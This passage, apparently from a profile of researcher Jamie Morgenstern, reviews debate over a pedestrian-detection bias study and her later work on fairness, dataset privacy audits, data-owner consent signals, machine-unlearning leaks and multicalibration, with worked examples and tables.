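The transport consultant Courtney Ehrlichman made the fullest case against the coverage in The Drive's *Racist Self-Driving Cars Concerns Are (Well-Intentioned) Clickbait*. She pointed out that most self-driving cars combine cameras with lidar and radar, which use lasers and radio waves and can't detect color. This is a strong objection to headlines about who gets hit, although it doesn't apply to cars that rely on cameras alone. Ehrlichman also argued that skin color is irrelevant because cars don't need to identify it. That is less convincing,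 since a camera-based model could perform worse on some people without classifying their skin. She had an interest in the industry and disclosed that one of the executives she quoted was a client.

Morgenstern's public comments were more modest than the headlines. She told Vox that the main lesson was that vision systems with a similar structure "should be looked at more closely". Georgia Tech explained that the team couldn't test carmakers' models and data because they weren't public, and Vox defended the study on the same grounds, according to The Week's *Self-driving cars 'less likely to spot black pedestrians'*. "Companies don't want the public to know about any issues of inaccuracy," Morgenstern told the university. Secrecy is a good reason to use public models, but it does not show that the carmakers' systems had the same problem. Morgenstern's home page includes publications from as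 late as 2024 but still lists the study as a working paper.

### What later studies found

The closest follow-up found almost no difference by skin tone. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the share of pedestrians that each of eight detectors missed. For skin tone they used BDD100K, with 3,513 labels, the same number that Wilson's team had collected for its training images. The skin-tone gap was 0.44 percentage points in the version published in 2024. The age gap was much larger, with a miss rate about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults.

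An earlier draft of the same paper put the skin-tone gap at 7.52 points. *No, Waymos aren't racist*, a 2026 article in The Argument, traced a recent claim in *The Atlantic* to that draft. The article noted that the small gap remaining in the later version favored darker-skinned people, and it attributed the change to a better image setup. If a technical setting can remove a seven-point gap, a five-point gap among 100 people is weak evidence of bias.

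In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) identified pose as another possible explanation for small gaps, though they did not test skin tone. Across nearly 195,000 pedestrians in European cities, detectors more often missed people seen from the side or standing with their legs together. Wilson and colleagues had not checked for pose, which could easily differ between two small groups by chance. A gap may still remain in some conditions, because Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite earlier work that found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light.

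Some researchers have since turned from studying how well cars detect pedestrians to studying how cars decide whether to stop for them. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests general-purpose AI models for the racial and gender biases that human drivers show when deciding whether to yield. Lidar would not prevent such a bias, because the bias would affect people the car had already detected.

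### A conference and an antitrust report

Shortly before the pedestrian study appeared, Morgenstern helped run FAT* 2019, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. It brought more than 500 people to Atlanta from January 29 to 31, 2019. Her home page lists her as general co-chair, while Georgia Tech's *Fairness in Machine Learning Conference Comes to Atlanta* (2019) lists her as a program chair alongside danah boyd, the founder of the research institute Data & Society.

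Morgenstern told the university that fairness means a system should work similarly well for all groups. Her earlier bandit papers had instead compared individuals by merit. She also wanted lawyers, policymakers and people from industry at the conference, because computer scientists talking only among themselves "will invariably get it wrong".

Morgenstern served on the market structure and antitrust subcommittee of the Committee for the Study of Digital Platforms and co-authored the subcommittee's report. The economist Fiona Scott Morton chaired the subcommittee, and the other members included Ariel Ezrachi, Bruno Jullien and Gene Kimmelman. The subject was closer to Morgenstern's doctoral research on markets than to her work on fairness.

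## What has she done at the University of Washington, and what is her role now?

Morgenstern joined the University of Washington's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering in 2019 and is now an associate professor there. Her home page still lists her as an assistant professor, but its newest papers are from 2024. The university's theory group, CS Theory @ UW, listed her among its faculty in November 2026. She has also been affiliated with Amazon since at least 2024.

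Much of her research at Washington concerns the people a model's data comes from, including users who switch services and job seekers whose résumés ended up in a training set without their knowledge.

### Grants and students

When Morgenstern was hired, Allen School (2019) said her research aimed to make models work equally well for different groups and harder to manipulate in areas such as lending and housing. She was also working on how to design auctions from past bids when bidders may have tried to game the system. Her earlier method with Roughgarden assumed an honest record of what past buyers were willing to pay.

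Both aims appear in the title of her CAREER award, "Strategic and Equity Considerations in Machine Learning". The National Science Foundation gives these grants to early-career faculty, and the Allen School's *Faculty Honors & Awards* includes her as a recipient. Morgenstern also lists funding from a Simons collaboration project, "The Theory of Computing for Fairness".

Her home page lists three current PhD students: Rachel Hong, Claire Zhang and Chloe Yang. Hong is first author on the privacy audit described below. Zhang studies uses of AI in decision-making that lead to inequitable outcomes, and co-authored both 2026 papers described below. Morgenstern's former students include Bhuvesh Kumar, whom she co-advised with Jake Abernethy, and Benjamin Wilson, first author on the pedestrian study. Her postdocs have been Matthäus Kleindessner, Sarah Dean and Min Jae Song.

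### Services that specialize

People tend to leave services that work badly for them, and the services are then trained only on data from those who stay. Morgenstern studied this feedback, known as participation dynamics, with Dean, Maryam Fazel, Mihaela Curmei and Lillian Ratliff in *Emergent Specialization from Participation Dynamics and Multi-Learner Retraining* (2024). In their model, users move to the service that suits them best, each service retrains on its current users, and the system settles into a state where the services are specialized.

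Suppose two news apps each choose what share of their stories should be local. Group A has 100 people who want 20%, and group B has 100 who want 80%. Each app sets its share to the average of what its users want. Then half of the people who would be better off with the other app switch, and both apps retrain.

| Round | App 1's users | App 1's local share | App 2's users | App 2's local share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
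| Start | 60 A, 40 B | 44% | 40 A, 60 B | 56% |
| 1 | 80 A, 20 B | 32% | 20 A, 80 B | 68% |
| 2 | 90 A, 10 B | 26% | 10 A, 90 B | 74% |
| 3 | 95 A, 5 B | 23% | 5 A, 95 B | 77% |

The apps start only 12 points apart, but each ends up serving one group. An even split would not last either. If each app had 50 members of each group, both would show 50% local news and nobody would have a reason to move. But if one member of group A switched by chance, her new app would shift slightly toward group A's taste, and others would follow.

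Specialization helps everyone in this example, because a single app for both groups would stay at 50%, 30 points from what either group wants. It helps less when there are more groups than services. Suppose a third group of 100 people wants 50%. If they join group A's app, it moves to 35%, while group B still gets the 80% it wants. If they join group B's app instead, it moves to 65%, and group A gets the 20% it wants. Both outcomes are stable, so how well an app serves a group can depend on where other people happened to start. A second 2024 paper by the same team and two others, *Initializing Services in Interactive ML Systems for Diverse Users*, is about choosing the starting points.

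The model assumes that people can tell which service suits them and are free to switch. This is reasonable for news apps but not for facial recognition, which often scans people who never chose to use it. With Erik Learned-Miller, Vicente Ordóñez and Joy Buolamwini, Morgenstern wrote a white paper, *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Wild*, calling for a new federal office to sort uses of the technology by risk and set controls to match, much as the Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices.

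### Personal data in CommonPool

People also have little say over whether their pictures become training data. DataComp CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images for training AI models, drawn from web pages archived between 2014 and 2022. Its creators distribute the captions and the images' web addresses, so users have to download the pictures themselves. In a datasheet, a kind of document that Morgenstern had helped devise, the creators warned that the collection was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data. By default, the download tool blurs faces that the creators' software detected.

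In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), Morgenstern and her co-authors, including two from Washington's law school, examined how much personal information remained in a collection of 12.8 billion images. In April 2025 they downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection, used software to find likely cases, and checked these by hand.

| | Résumés | Faces left unblurred |
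|---|---|---|
| Images searched | 12.8 million | 100,000 |
| Flagged by software | 3,770 | 1,445 |
| Confirmed by hand | 168 | 854 |
| Estimate for all of CommonPool | 136,000 to 200,000 | 100 to 119 million |

To find résumés, the software searched the text in each image for terms such as "curriculum vitae". The researchers discarded fake and illegible ones, which left 805, and then looked for each person online. They counted a résumé only if they found a LinkedIn profile, news article or similar page with the same name and at least three other matching details, such as a job title, city or graduation year. They counted 168, which suggests about 168,000 in the whole collection, since the sample was a thousandth of it. The range in the table allows for chance.

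They ran Amazon's Rekognition software on a sample of images to look for faces that the creators' software had missed. Real human faces appeared in 854 images where the creators' software had detected none, or 0.85% of the sample, which suggests about 109 million such images in the whole collection.

The résumé figure is probably low, because the search missed résumés without the chosen terms and the researchers couldn't confirm people with private profiles. But the figure counts images rather than people, and 20 of the 168 résumés had copies on several image-hosting sites. Most of the unblurred faces were smaller than 20 by 20 pixels, so they would be hard to recognize.

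The sample also included small numbers of credit cards with their security codes, passports, driver's licenses and children's birth certificates. One military document showed a person's Social Security number. An account in that person's name had posted the document on social media, but CommonPool's copy came from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed that copy.

Hong and colleagues argue that privacy law can still apply to information that has been put online. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation protects data about identifiable people even if it is public. California and Oregon exempt "publicly available" information, but when the information comes from the individual, a company needs a reasonable basis for believing that he or she made it public. Hong and colleagues argue that a company can't have that basis when it uses a program to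 copy billions of images without regard to context.

This is a good argument against exempting the whole collection, but it doesn't show that the law protects every item in it. Hong and colleagues accept that some news photographs and public posts may qualify as publicly available, and that California's law may not apply to CommonPool's creators because it covers only for-profit businesses above certain thresholds. The law is more likely to apply to large companies that train models on the data. The researchers want state legislatures to explicitly exclude indiscriminately scraped data from the exemption, which suggests that current law is less clear than their strongest statements imply.

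### How data owners refuse

In a follow-up, *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, November 2025), Morgenstern and her co-authors searched CommonPool for four kinds of signal that owners don't want others to copy or reuse their images.

| Signal | What they found |
|---|---|
| Copyright notice | On about 122 million images with English captions |
| Watermark | On 9% to 13% of images |
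| Terms of service | Of images from the 50 largest web domains, 60% came from domains that prohibit scraping |
| robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs where they may go | Where the file mentioned OpenAI's crawler, 93% of images came from sites that banned it completely |

The searches turned up largely different images, so a developer who checks for only one signal will miss many that the other searches would find. Watermarks are also hard to detect automatically. On a standard test set, 97% of the images that one detector flagged had a watermark, but on CommonPool only 43% did. The detectors often mistook other text for a watermark.

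A ban in robots.txt is easy to bypass, even by accident. It applies to programs by name, and CommonPool's download tool doesn't identify itself as OpenAI's crawler or any other banned program. Some sites probably added their bans after the web archive copied their pages, but CommonPool still links to the images.

Not all of these signals are refusals of AI training, since a copyright notice is a claim of ownership and a general warning against copying. The figure for terms of service is uncertain because nearly half of the images from the largest domains were on hosting or content-delivery services, whose terms may differ from those of the website that displayed the image. CommonPool doesn't record which page an image came from, so Lee and colleagues couldn't check whether the terms differed. They recommend that future datasets include the page address, and that everyone involved agree on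 one way to express consent, preferably by opting in.

### Amazon and machine unlearning

An image still influences models trained on it after it is removed from the dataset. Machine unlearning tries to remove that influence by updating a model as if it had never been trained on a given person's data. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024), Morgenstern, Kearns, Roth and three co-authors studied how the update can reveal the deleted data.

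The paper lists her affiliations as the University of Washington and Amazon AWS AI/ML, part of the company's cloud-computing business. The CommonPool audit and the consent study list the same two, and her 2026 papers list Washington and just "Amazon". None of them gives her title at Amazon or says when she started there.

Deletion can expose a record because an attacker can compare the model before and after. Suppose a company publishes the average salary of five employees, $60,000. One employee asks the company to delete her record, and the average falls to $55,000. Neither average alone reveals her salary, but anyone who saw both can calculate that she earns 5 × 60,000 − 4 × 55,000 = $80,000.

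The same thing can happen with a simple predictive model. Suppose a hospital fits a straight line to predict patients' yearly costs, in thousands of dollars, from their number of past stays. The original line is

cost = −0.8 + 2.2 × stays.

After one patient asks for deletion, the hospital refits the line and gets

cost = stays.

Subtracting the new line from the old one gives a change of −0.8 in the intercept and 1.2 in the slope. If the hospital uses least squares, the standard way to fit a line, these changes reveal the missing patient through two equations:

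n × (−0.8) + S × 1.2 = r

S × (−0.8) + Q × 1.2 = r × (her number of stays)

Here n is the original number of patients, S is the sum of their stays, Q is the sum of the squares of their stays, and r is the difference between her cost and the new line's prediction for her. If the four original patients had 0, 1, 2 and 3 stays, then n = 4, S = 6 and Q = 14. The first equation gives r = 4, and the second gives 12. So she had 12 / 4 = 3 stays, and her cost was 3 + 4 = 7, or $7,000.

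A real attacker wouldn't usually know these totals, but could estimate them from data on similar people. Differential privacy, which Morgenstern had studied for her PhD, would limit the leak.

### Forecasts that hold for many groups

In 2026 Morgenstern wrote two papers on multicalibration with Roth, Zhang and Zhiming Huang, who is also at Washington. A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen. For example, it should rain on 20% of the days given a 20% chance of rain. Multicalibration requires this within each of many groups, which may overlap.

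Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on 100 days, half in summer and half in winter. It rains on 5 of the summer days (10%) and 15 of the winter days (30%). The forecasts are calibrated overall, because it rains on 20 of the 100 days, but they are not multicalibrated for the two seasons, because they are too high in summer and too low in winter. With demographic groups in place of seasons, the same test can detect a model that overestimates risk for one group and underestimates it for another. Morgenstern, Kearns, Roth and three others had already applied multicalibration to fairness in a 2023 paper.

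Each group's total is the sum of the differences between the expected and actual number of events at each forecast value, ignoring their signs. The error is the largest of these totals. In the example, the forecaster expected 10 rainy days in each season and was wrong by 5 both times, so the error is 5.

The first paper, *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, May 2026), is about making forecasts one at a time without assuming that the future will resemble the past. In the worst case, the total error over T forecasts must grow roughly as T^(2/3). For a million forecasts, that is about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the chance of the event being forecast, such as rain, never changes and there are no separate groups, the error can be as low as about √T, or 1,000. The paper's algorithm achieves both rates without requiring advance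 information about which case applies.

The algorithm begins with a single interval covering all probabilities from 0 to 1, and forecasts the midpoint, 50%. After using an interval often enough, the algorithm splits it in half, which allows more precise forecasts. Splitting too early would leave too little data for each half. If an interval has width w and the algorithm has used it N times, the error from imprecision is about N × w and the error from chance is about √N. The algorithm splits the interval when these errors are equal, which happens when N is about 1/w². Each new half then needs about four times as many forecasts before it splits again. When the true chance of rain is stable, the algorithm soon stops using intervals far from it, so it creates few unnecessary ones.

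The October paper, *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026), extends the idea to forecasts with more than two possible outcomes, such as the next word in a sentence. In the worst case, the error grows much faster as the number of outcomes rises. But real probabilities often vary in simpler ways. A shop's sales of 11 products, for example, might always blend a weekday pattern and a weekend pattern. The 11 probabilities then lie on a one-dimensional line, although in general they could vary in 10 dimensions.

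With n outcomes and probabilities that vary in s dimensions, the algorithm's error is of order n^(1/(s+2)) × T^((s+1)/(s+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 11 products and a million forecasts, this gives:

| How the true probabilities vary | s | Approximate total error |
|---|---|---|
| They never change | 0 | 3,300 |
| They blend two fixed patterns | 1 | 22,000 |
| They vary without restriction | 10 | 386,000 |

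The algorithm doesn't need s or the patterns as input. Huang and colleagues also proved that no method can achieve a substantially better rate in general.

These figures show how the error grows, but they are not guarantees for a million forecasts. The theorem also includes an unspecified constant and a squared logarithm. The squared logarithm is about 400 in this example, even with no separate groups and a 5% chance of failure. Multiplying 22,000 by 400 gives 8.8 million, but the error over a million forecasts can never exceed 2 million. Unless the constant is well below 1, the guarantee for two blended patterns becomes useful only over much longer runs.
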